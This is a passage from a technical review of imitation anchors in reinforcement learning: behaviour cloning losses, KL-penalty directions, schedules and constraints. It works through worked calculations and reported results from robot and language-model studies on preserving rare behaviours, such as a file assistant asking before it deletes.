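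Nair and colleagues instead used the critic to choose which actions to clone. They had 100 demonstrations of each task, but many were poor, and only seven of those for sliding a puck to a target succeeded. A constant cloning loss would have kept training the policy to imitate the failures. They therefore cloned a demonstrated action only if its value under the critic was higher than that of the policy's own action, Q(s,a) > Q(s,π(s)). The arm learned block pushing four times as fast as it did without demonstrations, and it learned to pick up blocks, which it never did without them.

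This filter removes the imitation loss wherever the critic assigns a higher value to the policy's action, even if its estimate leaves out something relevant. In the deletion example, asking the user has an expected return of 0.8 and deleting at once has 1, so the filter stops cloning the demonstrations of asking once the policy chooses to delete. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) loosens the condition to Q(s,a) > Q(s,π(s)) − ε · |Q(s,π(s))|, so the filter drops fewer demonstrations. The demonstrations of asking would then pass only if ε were above 0.2.

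The filter also depends on the critic early in training, when the critic is least reliable. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter did worse in every test than a cloning weight that decreased smoothly. The researchers suggest that abrupt switching hurt training and that the critic's early mistakes weakened the guidance from the demonstrations.

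*AWAC* (2020) uses weighted imitation as the whole policy update. It keeps demonstrations and new experience in one buffer, trains a critic on both, and then trains the policy with

L = −E_buffer[exp(A/β) · log π(a|s)].

The policy can still discover new behaviour, because its actions vary and those that turn out well get large weights. There is no λ to tune, but the influence of the demonstrations depends on their share of the buffer. Suppose the buffer starts with 10,000 demonstrated steps and discards nothing. The demonstrations make up 10% of it after 90,000 new steps and 1% after 990,000. With random sampling, their influence fades even without a schedule. Drawing a fixed share of every batch from the demonstrations prevents this. *AW-Opt* (2021) later combined advantage-weighted regression with QT-Opt, an earlier reinforcement-learning method for robots that act from camera images.

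SAGE, a more recent method, adds advantage-weighted cloning to PPO. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with help from a vision-language model, which suggests an action whenever the small policy is uncertain. The agent carries out the suggested action. PPO trains the policy on its own actions, weighted cloning trains it on the suggested ones, and the critic learns from both.

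The split matters because PPO learns slowly from actions that have low probability under the policy. With a clipping range of 20%, PPO stops raising an action's probability once it has gone from 0.01 to 0.012 in one round of updates, while cloning continues to raise it.

SAGE uses exponential weights, capped at 20, in its cloning loss. Across six tasks, with three training runs each, weighting brought no consistent benefit over uniform cloning, but removing the cloning loss caused collapse even when a rule-based expert gave the suggestions. On a card-matching task, the policy scored 1.00 with weighted cloning, 0.98 with uniform cloning and 0 with no cloning. On a task of crossing a frozen lake, the scores were 0.10, 0.18 and 0. Early in training the critic has seen few successes, so it assigns similar advantages to good and bad suggestions, which gives them similar weights.

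The quality of the suggestions mattered more. On a task that required crossing a gap in lava, PPO alone scored 0.95, SAGE scored 0.69, and SAGE with random suggestions scored 0. These policies started untrained, so the experiment measures how well they learned from a teacher, not how well they retained previously learned behaviour.

### Weighted cloning compared with a policy gradient

If the critic can train the policy directly, it may not need to weight the demonstrations as well. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested ways of turning a trained critic into a policy using only stored data. One was exponentially weighted cloning. Another was a policy gradient with a uniform cloning term, which maximises

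E[Q(s, μ(s)) + α · log π(a|s)],

where μ(s) is the policy's average action, a is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the cloning.

They tuned each method separately and ran both with two critics in each of eight environments. The policy gradient did about as well as weighted cloning, or better, in 15 of the 16 settings. With one of the critics, it scored 191 to weighted cloning's 99 on a simulated walker with exploratory data, and 86 to 80 on kitchen tasks.

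One explanation is that weighted cloning can't move beyond the recorded actions. Suppose two demonstrations in the same state use steering values of 0.2 and 0.4, and the critic rates a steering value a as −(a − 0.7)², which peaks at 0.7. Weighted cloning can't bring the average action above 0.4, whatever the weights. A policy gradient that follows the critic, with a penalty of 0.25 times the mean squared distance from the demonstrations, settles at 0.62.

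Sharp weights also lower the effective sample size, and Park and colleagues found that weighted cloning overfitted a small dataset at a low temperature. Their third explanation concerns flexible networks trained on data in which each state appears only once. Because every weight is positive, the loss raises the probability of poor actions too, so a network that can memorise the action for every state may end up doing plain cloning, whatever the weights.

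Park and colleagues recommend never using weighted cloning for this purpose. Their result counts less against weighted anchors, because the joint loss already contains a reinforcement term that can search for better actions. They also did not test a policy gradient with a weighted cloning term, and they compared the two methods only on stored data. But the result suggests using the critic mainly in the reinforcement term and giving the anchor mild or uniform weights. A policy that improves by steering at 0.62, however, no longer does what either demonstrator did. If 0.2 and 0.4 were safe for a reason the critic doesn't measure, the policy has lost that safety.

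### Four schedules for the anchor

| Schedule | Rule for λ | If the reward works against a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Keep λ constant | The anchor resists throughout training |
| Faded | Lower λ to zero by a chosen step | Resistance ends at that step |
| Adaptive | Tie λ to a signal such as the policy's uncertainty | Resistance depends on whether the signal registers the loss |
| Constraint | Raise λ while imitation error exceeds a limit, and lower it otherwise | Resistance grows once the measured error passes the limit |

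A fixed schedule is the simplest to reason about, but it keeps pulling the policy back toward the demonstrations even after the policy has found something better. Wołczyk and colleagues used one for the data anchor that preserved the policy's Sokoban skill in NetHack.

SAGE has a form of adaptive schedule, because it requests suggestions only when the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, is above a threshold. As the policy becomes more certain, suggestions become rare and the cloning loss fades, but Bonetta and colleagues point out that a policy can become certain while still performing poorly. Over the whole of training, SAGE requested suggestions on between 1.2% and 13.3% of steps in the six main tasks.

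Uncertainty is therefore a poor signal for preserving behaviour. If the file assistant asks before half of its deletions, its entropy is the maximum possible for two actions, but if it asks before only 1%, its entropy is 8% of that maximum. A schedule based on uncertainty would reduce the imitation weight just as the behaviour disappeared.

Another adaptive rule sets λ so that the length of the weighted cloning gradient is a chosen fraction of the length of the reinforcement gradient. If the reinforcement gradient has length 2 and the cloning gradient has length 0.5, a target fraction of 0.25 requires λ = 1. This corrects for changes in scale, but λ needs an upper limit. If the policy matches the demonstrations so well that the cloning gradient shrinks to 0.01, the rule would set λ to 50 and amplify noise.

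### A constraint with a multiplier

A constraint lets the developer choose how much imitation error to accept and leaves λ to the training program. Let d be the limit on the average cloning loss and η the step size for λ. After each policy update, the program measures the loss on demonstrations and computes

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (L_BC − d)).

Suppose λ starts at 1.0, with a limit of d = 0.40 and a step size of η = 0.5. The cloning loss is 0.60, which is 0.20 above the limit, so λ rises to 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.10. After the next updates, the policy follows the demonstrations more closely, and the loss falls to 0.34. This is 0.06 below the limit, so λ falls to 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 1.07. If the loss stays below the limit, λ keeps falling and may reach zero. Unlike the weight of a faded anchor, λ rises again if the loss later goes above the limit.

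The limit must be achievable. If the demonstrators chose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time in every state, even a perfect copy would have an average loss of 0.325, so a limit of 0.30 would make λ rise without end. The cloned policy's loss before reinforcement learning is a sensible starting point for the limit.

The average loss can also stay within its limit while a rare behaviour disappears. Suppose a behaviour makes up 1% of the demonstrations, and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01. Its own loss rises from 0.1 to 4.6, but the average rises by only 0.045. In the example above, the average would go from 0.34 to 0.385, which is still within the limit, so λ would continue to fall as the behaviour disappeared. A developer can avoid this by giving each behaviour that must be preserved its own limit and multiplier.

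*Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier on an imitation reward to train simulated racing cars to drive like professionals. Engineers want such cars for testing vehicle set-ups, where a fast lap is of little use if no human would drive that way. The cars earn the imitation reward, in addition to their other rewards, for staying near a human driver's line, and the multiplier should rise when the average imitation reward falls below a limit. The researchers write the multiplier's objective as a loss, α · (limit − average imitation reward), where α is the multiplier. Implementations must maximise this quantity, because minimising it would lower the multiplier when imitation is poor.

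The table shows the results on one track, averaged over 20 training runs. Each run counts its fastest lap.

| Training | Lap time | Average distance from the human line |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation reward | 67.2 s | 0.77 m |
| Imitation reward with a fixed coefficient | 67.0 s | 0.45 m |
| Learned imitation reward with a fixed coefficient | 66.8 s | 0.13 m |
| Constraint with a multiplier | 66.2 s | 0.29 m |

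The constrained cars were the fastest and stayed reasonably close to the human line. The same limit worked on two other tracks, while the results with fixed coefficients varied from track to track. The constrained cars were also the only ones that learned to predict their path and earned rewards for the prediction, so the constraint does not explain their whole advantage.

The developer's measure of imitation determines which behaviour the constraint preserves. Ju and colleagues measured distance from the driving line, and the trained car stopped copying one of the human driver's pedal habits. At two points on the track, the driver lifted off the throttle before braking, but the car kept the throttle on for longer. This made the car faster, and the researchers regard it as correcting a mistake. A useful pedal habit could have disappeared in the same way without violating the constraint. The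 imitation reward also acts only in situations that the car reaches, so, like the policy anchor, it is weak at protecting skills needed later.

### Evidence for fading the anchor

The best case for fading comes from experiments in which a strong anchor prevents an early collapse but later limits the policy's performance. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) pretrained simulated robots on recorded data and then continued with reinforcement learning. Its main method is a policy anchor that uses reverse KL and lowers λ linearly to zero. Without the anchor, performance dropped sharply at the start. A constant λ also reduced this early collapse but limited final success on some tasks.

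The researchers also tested cloning on the recorded data, with λ set to 1 or 10. The early drop in the table is the fall, in percentage points, from the starting success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps. Each result averages five training runs. The researchers did not report results for fixed cloning on the maze.

| Task | Starting λ | Final success, faded | Early drop, faded | Final success, fixed | Early drop, fixed |
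|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | 1 | 99% | 69 | 96% | 68 |
| Kitchen tasks | 10 | 99% | 11 | 57% | 22 |
| Turning a pen | 1 | 95% | 62 | 97% | 57 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 98% | 15 | 93% | 7 |
| Maze | 1 | 94% | 23 | – | – |
| Maze | 10 | 85% | 31 | – | – |

On the kitchen task, strong cloning prevented most of the early drop, and the robot reached 99% success when the cloning was faded but only 57% when it stayed strong. On the pen task, strong fixed cloning gave the smallest early drop, and final success was only five points lower than with fading. With weaker cloning, the drop exceeded 55 points on both tasks, whether or not the cloning faded.

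When λ was raised from 1 to 10 in the maze, final success fell by nine points and the early drop grew by eight. Both differences are less than twice their standard error, so they may be due to chance. The result suggests that stronger cloning may reduce performance, but it does not show that cloning is worse than no cloning, because no maze run used the same set-up without it.

Cho and colleagues support fading the anchor with a bound on the reward that training loses compared with the best policy. One term in the bound is the number of anchored steps multiplied by the gap in return between the pretrained policy and the best one. Each anchored step adds six times as much to this term when the gap is 0.3 as when it is 0.05, so a weak pretrained policy needs a shorter anchor. In their experiments, the anchor also prevented more of the early collapse when the pretrained policy was good. But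 the bound measures only reward, not the value of a behaviour such as asking before a deletion, so it can't be used to decide when to end an anchor that protects such behaviour.

Results from a large robot model support the same conclusion, though more weakly. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* kept λ constant for the first 100,000 steps, lowered it linearly to zero over the next 200,000, and trained without an anchor for the remaining 700,000. With this schedule, both the data anchor and the policy anchor beat plain reinforcement learning.

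The researchers compared fading with a constant λ only for the policy anchor. Starting from λ = 0.6, the faded version had a success rate of 93% in familiar scenes and 77% in altered ones, compared with 86% and 75% for the constant version. Differences of this size may be due to chance. Each setting had only one or two training runs, and a faded anchor that started at 0.1 reached 68% in familiar scenes, seven points below training with no anchor. The constant version needs an extra pass through the frozen model at every step, which is a practical reason to prefer fading when the results are close.

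### When continued cloning does harm

Cloning can cause the forgetting it is meant to prevent if the demonstrations are no longer in the data. After Islam and colleagues deleted their recordings, the cloning loss trained the policy to copy its own recent actions. The policy's error on a held-out set of the old recordings rose sharply within 100,000 steps, and its actions became less varied. The agent then explored less, and the critic lost much of its ability to distinguish good states from bad ones because it was trained on too few kinds of outcome.

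Stopping the cloning early worked best. On the task with two cubes, freezing the clone immediately gave the 85% success reported earlier, while stopping after 200,000 steps gave 71%, after 500,000 gave 53%, and after 800,000 gave 61%. Never stopping did worst, at 40%. Filling the buffer with 25,000 steps from the pretrained policy before training prevented total collapse, but the agent still did much better if cloning stopped as well.

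Anchors were still useful in some cases. One algorithm trains a separate policy with a term that keeps it close to the frozen clone, and success fell to zero when the researchers removed that term. On two tasks with human demonstrations, freezing the clone did as well as training that kept the recordings. The main lesson is to check which data the cloning loss samples. A loss that draws from the general replay buffer may start as a data anchor but become self-imitation once new experience replaces the demonstrations. Keeping the data did not always help, however. Performance fell towards zero with a diffusion policy on the task where a four-legged robot moves a ball, when cloning continued on a buffer that still held all the recordings.

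An imitation loss can also slow learning when conditions have changed since the demonstrations were recorded. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, pretrained simulated legged robots under normal conditions, then disturbed their joint commands to mimic faulty motors. Keeping the cloning term during fine-tuning slowed improvement and slightly lowered final performance on all the robots. If a joint delivers only 70% of the force the policy commands, the policy has to command about 1.4 times as much as before, but the cloning term pulls it back towards the old command.

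Removing the term may also worsen performance under normal conditions. In a related experiment, Ayabe and colleagues used a different pretraining algorithm and no cloning during the second stage. A one-legged robot's score under the worst faults rose from 16 to 67, but its score under normal conditions fell from 108 to 74. The other two robots improved in both conditions. They did not repeat this experiment with cloning in the second stage, so it is unclear whether cloning would have prevented the one-legged robot's drop.

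### After the anchor reaches zero

A faded anchor stops protecting a behaviour once λ reaches zero, and a longer fade only delays that point. From then on, the policy keeps the behaviour only if the reward supports it or nothing in training disturbs it. In the deletion example, suppose the anchor has held the probability of asking at 0.9 until λ reaches zero. With exact updates and a step size of 0.1, the probability falls to 0.5 after about 330 more updates and to 0.1 after another 330.

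Most of the evidence for fading the imitation loss comes from tasks where the demonstrations and the reward have the same goal. A kitchen robot that has learned to open a cupboard keeps earning reward for opening it, so reinforcement learning can maintain the behaviour as the imitation loss fades. The studies measured success and early collapse, which would not reveal the loss of a behaviour that doesn't affect the reward.

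A developer can therefore use different schedules for different demonstrations. λ can fade to zero for demonstrations that mainly help the policy learn the task. Demonstrations of behaviours that the reward ignores or opposes need a λ that stays above zero, or a constraint measured on those behaviours alone. If the anchor for a behaviour fades, the developer should keep testing that behaviour well after λ reaches zero, because the anchor's recent influence still affects the policy when the fade ends.

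## How strong the anchor must be to keep a rare behaviour

Whether an anchor keeps a behaviour that the reward undervalues depends on λ, how much less reward the behaviour earns, and how often it appears in the demonstrations. A single-state model with invented numbers illustrates how these combine, but it does not predict what a real system will do.

### The survival calculation

Take the deletion example again, where deleting at once earns 1 and asking first earns 0.8 on average, but suppose the demonstrators asked only 2% of the time. For each behaviour i, let π_i be the policy's probability, r_i the reward, d_i the share of the demonstrations and w_i the imitation weight. With a data anchor, training maximises

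Σ π_i·r_i + λ · Σ d_i·w_i·log π_i.

The best policy follows in four steps:

1. Subtract μ·(Σ π_i − 1), where μ is a multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Set the derivative for each behaviour to zero, which gives r_i + λ·d_i·w_i/π_i − μ = 0.
3. Solve for the probability: π_i = λ·d_i·w_i/(μ − r_i).
4. Find the μ for which the probabilities sum to 1. With uniform weights and λ = 0.1, μ is 1.0987. Deleting gets 0.098/0.0987, or 99.3%, and asking gets 0.002/0.2987, or 0.67%.

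With a reverse-KL penalty, the second term becomes −λ·KL(π‖d), and the same steps give π_i ∝ d_i·exp(r_i/λ). This has the same form as the target from which exponential imitation weights are derived. At λ = 0.1, the probability of asking is 0.28%.

| λ | Share of asking with a data anchor | Share of asking with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67% | 1.64% |
| 0.1 | 0.67% | 0.28% |
| 0.02 | 0.18% | 0.0001% |
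| 0.01 | 0.095% | 0.000000004% |

When λ is small, the share of asking falls roughly in proportion to λ under the data anchor, but exponentially under reverse KL. If both behaviours earn the same reward, both methods keep that share at 2% for any λ above zero.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty gives every action a probability above zero if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is weak. In the table, the reverse-KL policy at λ = 0.02 asks roughly once in a million deletions, which is above zero but too rare to be useful to the user.

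If a rare behaviour earns Δ less reward than the common one, a data anchor keeps approximately λ/(λ + Δ) of its demonstrated share, and reverse KL keeps approximately exp(−Δ/λ). To keep half the share, λ must be about equal to Δ with a data anchor and about 1.4 times Δ with reverse KL. To keep 90%, λ must be at least nine times Δ with either method. The choice between them matters most when the anchor is weak.

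### Weights computed from the same reward

Weighting the anchor by advantage counts the reward twice, in the reinforcement term and in the anchor. The demonstrators' average reward is 0.996, so asking has an advantage of −0.196. At a temperature of β = 0.1, asking has a weight of exp(−1.96), or 0.14, while deleting has a weight of 1.04. With λ = 0.1, the trained policy asks only 0.09% of the time, about a third as often as under plain reverse KL.

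Advantage weights help when the rare behaviour earns more reward than the alternative. If asking earned 1 and deleting earned 0.8, uniform weights would raise asking from 2% to 52%, and advantage weights to 58%. Such weights therefore give more protection to rare behaviours that earn a high reward and less to those whose reward is too low.

### What each direction of KL preserves

With uniform weights, the data anchor has the same optimum as a forward-KL penalty towards a frozen policy that matches the demonstrators. This penalty keeps more of a rare behaviour than a reverse-KL penalty does at the same λ. It also keeps more of the demonstrators' mistakes, because the formula uses only each behaviour's share and reward, which can be the same for an undervalued behaviour and a bad one.

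*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for this cost. Suppose the reference answers correctly with probability q, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The best policy's probability of a correct answer is

- forward KL: (1 − λ + √((λ − 1)² + 4λq)) / 2
- reverse KL: σ(logit(q) + 1/λ), where σ is the logistic function and logit is its inverse.

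If the reference is right half the time and λ = 0.1, forward KL leaves 4.8% wrong answers and reverse KL leaves 0.005%.

This trade-off may explain why experiments on the direction of KL have produced conflicting results. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths and database queries. They sampled answers from the starting model to find questions it already answered almost perfectly. During training, they applied forward KL to stored correct answers to those questions and used no penalty on the other questions. They compared this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to each question and scores each against the group's average.

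Forward KL improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of solving a problem within several attempts. Models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The reverse-KL model also used only one style of solution by the end, while the forward-KL model kept several. But Li and colleagues stored only one answer per question, so a method the model used 2% of the time would supply only about 2% of the anchor data.

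*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the opposite result on maths with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Reverse KL worked better than forward KL, and the researchers suggest that forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful. Dropping weaker methods can help if accuracy is the only goal. However, their method also used the KL term to assign credit to individual words, so the choice of anchor was not tested separately.

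A KL penalty may also be labelled as one direction in the code but have the gradient of the other. Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* that GRPO's usual estimate of reverse KL has the correct average value but the gradient of forward KL. It is still less safe than a data anchor because it is computed on the policy's own outputs. If the reference asks 2% of the time and the policy asks once in a million, the estimate pulls asking up with a factor of 20,000, but only on the one output in a million that contains it. Until the policy samples such an output, it gets almost no signal that the behaviour is missing.

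### Four remedies and their costs

The table shows each remedy applied to the one-state model at λ = 0.1. The last column shows what happens if the reward turns out not to disfavour asking.

| Anchor on the demonstrations | Share of asking if it earns 0.8 | Share of asking if it earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 0.67% | 2% |
| Advantage weights, β = 0.1 | 0.09% | 2% |
| Advantage weights with a minimum of 0.5 | 0.33% | 2% |
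| Uniform weights, with asking resampled to 20% of the batch | 7.0% | 20% |
| A separate judge gives asking a weight of 3 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Uniform weights, plus a constraint that asking stays at 2% or more | 2.0% | 2% |

Resampling by behaviour means drawing demonstrations of the rare behaviour more often than they occur in the data. This also makes the anchor less noisy. A random batch of 128 demonstrations contains 2.6 cases of asking on average, and about 8% of batches contain none. A resampled batch contains about 26 cases.

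One drawback of resampling is that the final share depends on a reward gap that the developer rarely knows. For asking to stay at exactly 2%, it needs to make up 5.9% of the batch at λ = 0.1 and 22% at λ = 0.02. Resampling also requires labels for the behaviour, and repeating a few examples makes the network more likely to memorise them. If the developer resamples asking to 20% but leaves the advantage weights on, its final share is only about 1%.

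A minimum weight is easy to add and needs no labels, but it can only undo damage that the weights caused. Even a minimum of 1 would restore asking to only 0.66%. The minimum also applies to every bad action in the demonstrations. If dropping a cup would otherwise have a weight of 0.02, a minimum of 0.5 makes the policy imitate it 25 times as strongly.

A separate judge, either a person or a model, can raise the weight of asking without raising the weight of mistakes by scoring segments on qualities the reward leaves out. The developer has to pay for the judge and check it, and a judge that misses the same qualities as the reward adds nothing. The judge's scores affect only the anchor, so the reinforcement term still discourages asking as strongly as before.

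A separate constraint for each behaviour adjusts automatically to the gap. In the model, the extra multiplier on asking settles at 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, whatever the value of λ, and average reward falls by 0.004. The developer must list every behaviour to protect, collect labelled examples of each and set an achievable limit. Only the general anchor protects a behaviour missing from the list. For a short list of behaviours that must survive, this is the best of the four methods because the developer sets the outcome directly.

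### Large reward gaps and strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied the same problem in language models that learn from tasks with automatically checked answers. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training updates strengthen or weaken together. In their tests on maths problems, these groups largely matched what a reader would recognise as different solution methods.

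They prove that no fixed KL penalty can always prevent collapse. For any ε > 0, if the reward gap is large enough relative to the penalty strength, all strategies but one have a combined share of at most ε. The proof treats each strategy's reward as fixed over a short stretch of training, which makes it a version of the one-state model.

The two directions of KL have very different thresholds. If the best strategy starts with share ν, its rivals are certain to fall below ε when the gap divided by the penalty strength reaches

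- reverse KL: ln[(1 − ν)(1 − ε)/(ν·ε)]
- forward KL: (1 − ν)/ε.

The rate of asking falls from 2% to 0.1% when the reward gap is about 3 times the penalty strength λ under reverse KL, or about 20 times λ under forward KL. With a gap of 0.2, this happens at a λ of 0.066 under reverse KL and 0.01 under forward KL. The theorem is therefore a reason to check λ against the reward gap, but it does not show that every penalty fails in practice.

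Huang and colleagues extend the result to the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. At λ = 0.1, the best policy under their formula asks only about 0.02% of the time, less often than under reverse KL.

Their broader explanation of collapse is less secure. One theorem states that common training methods soon concentrate on a single strategy, and another states that good accuracy requires several. The researchers conclude that this conflict causes accuracy to crash. But the proof of the second theorem relies on each response's probability barely changing during the same short period in which, according to the first theorem, one strategy takes over. The contradiction might mean that one of the assumptions about step size and response length is wrong.

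Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Another language model suggests four methods for each training problem, and the trained model attempts the problem with each. A balancing term then compares how much the methods have gained since training began. For each method i, let z_i be the average log-probability of its correct responses minus its value under the starting model. The term is

KL(uniform‖softmax(z)),

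where softmax turns the four numbers into shares that sum to 1. If one method's log-probability has risen by 1 and the others have not changed, the shares are 47.5% and three of 17.5%. The gradient pushes the leading method down by 0.225 and each of the others up by 0.075. If all four rise equally, the term does nothing, so it does not stop the model from improving.

The table shows accuracy for the Qwen3-4B model on two mathematics competitions and a standard set of 500 problems.

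| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% |
| GRPO with a JS penalty | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.8% |
| GRPO with suggested methods only | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% |

The suggested methods made no difference without the balancing term. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain on the 2026 competition is four problems. The results with 128 attempts per problem are more relevant to rare behaviour, because a method the model seldom uses can still solve a problem once in that many tries. In those results, the advantage over the other training methods reached 33 points on AIME 2026 and 29 on AIME 2025. In the longer AIME 2026 runs, accuracy eventually collapsed under all the other training methods but stayed stable under Mesh Learning.

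Mesh Learning is the closest tested approach to a separate constraint for each behaviour, because it gives each method equal influence however rare it is. In the one-state model, a balancing term of strength 0.1 keeps asking at about 1.7%, and a strength of 0.02 still keeps it at 1.2%. However, Mesh Learning needs at least one correct response from each method, so it can't protect a behaviour that the reward marks as wrong. Its proof that every method survives also assumes that a suitable balance exists, which is not guaranteed.

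### Changing the reward instead of the anchor

Sinha and colleagues trace collapse to the expected-return objective and argue that a penalty only counteracts it. Their theorem covers training without a KL term. Collapse is no longer inevitable once the objective includes an anchor. In the one-state model, the rate of asking settles at 0.67%.

Their alternative, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the probability of that outcome, so common outcomes no longer get larger updates. Without a penalty, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to reward. In the deletion example, it would delete 56% of the time (1/1.8) and ask 44% of the time (0.8/1.8). This would preserve asking but make it 22 times as common as it was in the demonstrations. The policy would also regularly produce any poor outcome that earns some reward.

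This is useful when the aim is to find many valid answers. The researchers trained a language model on puzzles with several correct solutions and counted the correct solutions it found. Both methods in the table also used a KL penalty.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 10% | 61% |

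In practice, the program estimates each probability from a small group of samples. If the model asks 2% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 contain no asking, so scaling cannot reward it in those groups. Results on the first task ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the group size and on a limit that stops the program from dividing by very small numbers. The method also needs a way to tell when two responses count as the same outcome, and it does not work directly with methods that learn from a critic.

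*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a different change, which is to raise the reward of good responses that the reference rarely produces until the best policy chooses all good responses equally often. At λ = 0.1 under reverse KL, asking would need a reward of 1 + 0.1·ln(49), or 1.39, to reach 50%. Raising the reward only to 1, which removes the gap, would keep asking at the demonstrated 2% and is therefore the better target for preservation. However, a developer who could measure the gap that well could also correct the reward directly.

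### Applying KL only to correct outputs

An ordinary KL penalty holds back learning partly because it preserves wrong answers. Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), the method that *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* introduces, compares the two policies only on answers that a checker accepts:

KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺),

where π⁺ is the policy's distribution over correct answers, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 49% of the time, a rare correct one 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. It can move to 98%, 2% and 0% without any penalty, because the ratio between the correct answers stays the same. If the reward is simply 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the best policy is always correct and keeps the reference's ratios exactly.

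That guarantee no longer holds when one correct answer earns a higher reward than another. If the checker accepts both asking and immediate deletion, CoKL is the same as ordinary forward KL in the one-state model, and asking falls to 0.67% at λ = 0.1. If the checker rejects asking, CoKL does not protect it.

The researchers trained models on maths and then on general chat, with a penalty based on the models' earlier maths answers. The table shows how much maths ability the models kept. A score of 100 means no loss, and 0 means the same loss as with no penalty.

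| Penalty | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL on all answers | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Forward KL on all answers | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| Forward KL on correct answers | 74 | 73 | 43 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

The direction of KL mattered far more than the filter. With forward KL, using only correct answers raised or lowered retention by less than three points. CoKL had a clearer advantage in learning the new task, where at all three sizes its chat scores were slightly higher than those of training without a penalty. The score of −340 means that reverse KL lost over four times as much maths ability as training without a penalty, although this scale exaggerates differences when unpenalised training forgets little.

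This experiment also somewhat supports using a separate judge. A maths checker chose the answers in the anchor, while a different model scored the policy's chat responses. The anchor could therefore protect an ability that the chat reward did not measure. But the researchers tested a whole skill with thousands of examples, which is easier to preserve than a habit that appears in 2% of them.

### Where the one-state model misleads

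The formulas use the reward gap after any rescaling, which can be much larger than the original gap. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one of 16 responses asks and the other 15 delete, asking gets an advantage of −3.9, whether it earned 0.2 less or 0.002 less. For a rare behaviour, the effective gap is then about 3.9, and a data anchor with λ = 0.1 holds the rate of asking at only 0.05%. A developer who needs to preserve rare behaviours should consider leaving out this division, or should choose λ for the rescaled gap.

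The formulas also assume a fixed reference. Zhang and Ba replace it with a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. Combined with a more precise KL estimate, this raised a small model's score on an olympiad maths test from 50.8% to 53.9%. But when the policy loses a behaviour, a moving anchor loses it too. If each update keeps 99% of the old average, the starting model's contribution falls to 37% after 100 updates and to 0.004% after 1,000.

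A real network may also be unable to reach the policy that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a weak reverse-KL penalty is then especially risky. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. One is varied, gives valid answers 90% of the time and has a KL of 0.1 from the reference. The other repeats a few safe answers, is valid 95% of the time and has a KL of 3. The repetitive policy scores higher on the training objective whenever the penalty weight λ is below 0.05/2.9, or about 0.017, even if an ideal policy would be both valid and varied.

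Finally, the model understates the harm a strong anchor can do, because its policy already knows both behaviours and gives up at most 0.004 of reward to keep them. In real training, the policy also has to discover better behaviour, which an anchor can prevent. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes GRPO training on maths with a KL coefficient of 0.04, much larger than usual. The stronger penalty delayed collapse, but accuracy stayed well below that of the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts. The paper attributes this to the penalty holding the policy too close to its starting point. Strengthening the anchor only on the behaviours that need it is therefore safer than raising λ for everything.

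## Demonstration losses in the reinforcement learning of language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as an action and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. A segment is a run of tokens with one purpose, such as a step of reasoning, a call to a tool or a question to the user. The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, and GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A developer who wants to weight segments differently therefore needs a critic or a separate judge.

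A behaviour can depend on a single token. Suppose the file assistant starts its reply with "Should" when it asks before deleting and with "Deleting" when it doesn't. If reinforcement learning lowers the probability of "Should" from 0.9 to 0.001, the cloning loss on that token rises by 6.8. Averaged over a 500-token demonstration, the rise is only 0.014, which is easy to miss.

### Where the demonstrations come from

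An early data anchor for language models used ordinary text instead of demonstrations. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 to write responses that people preferred, its scores on several public language tests fell. The researchers added a term to the objective, which became

E[reward − β · log(π/π_ref)] + γ · E_pretraining[log π(x)].

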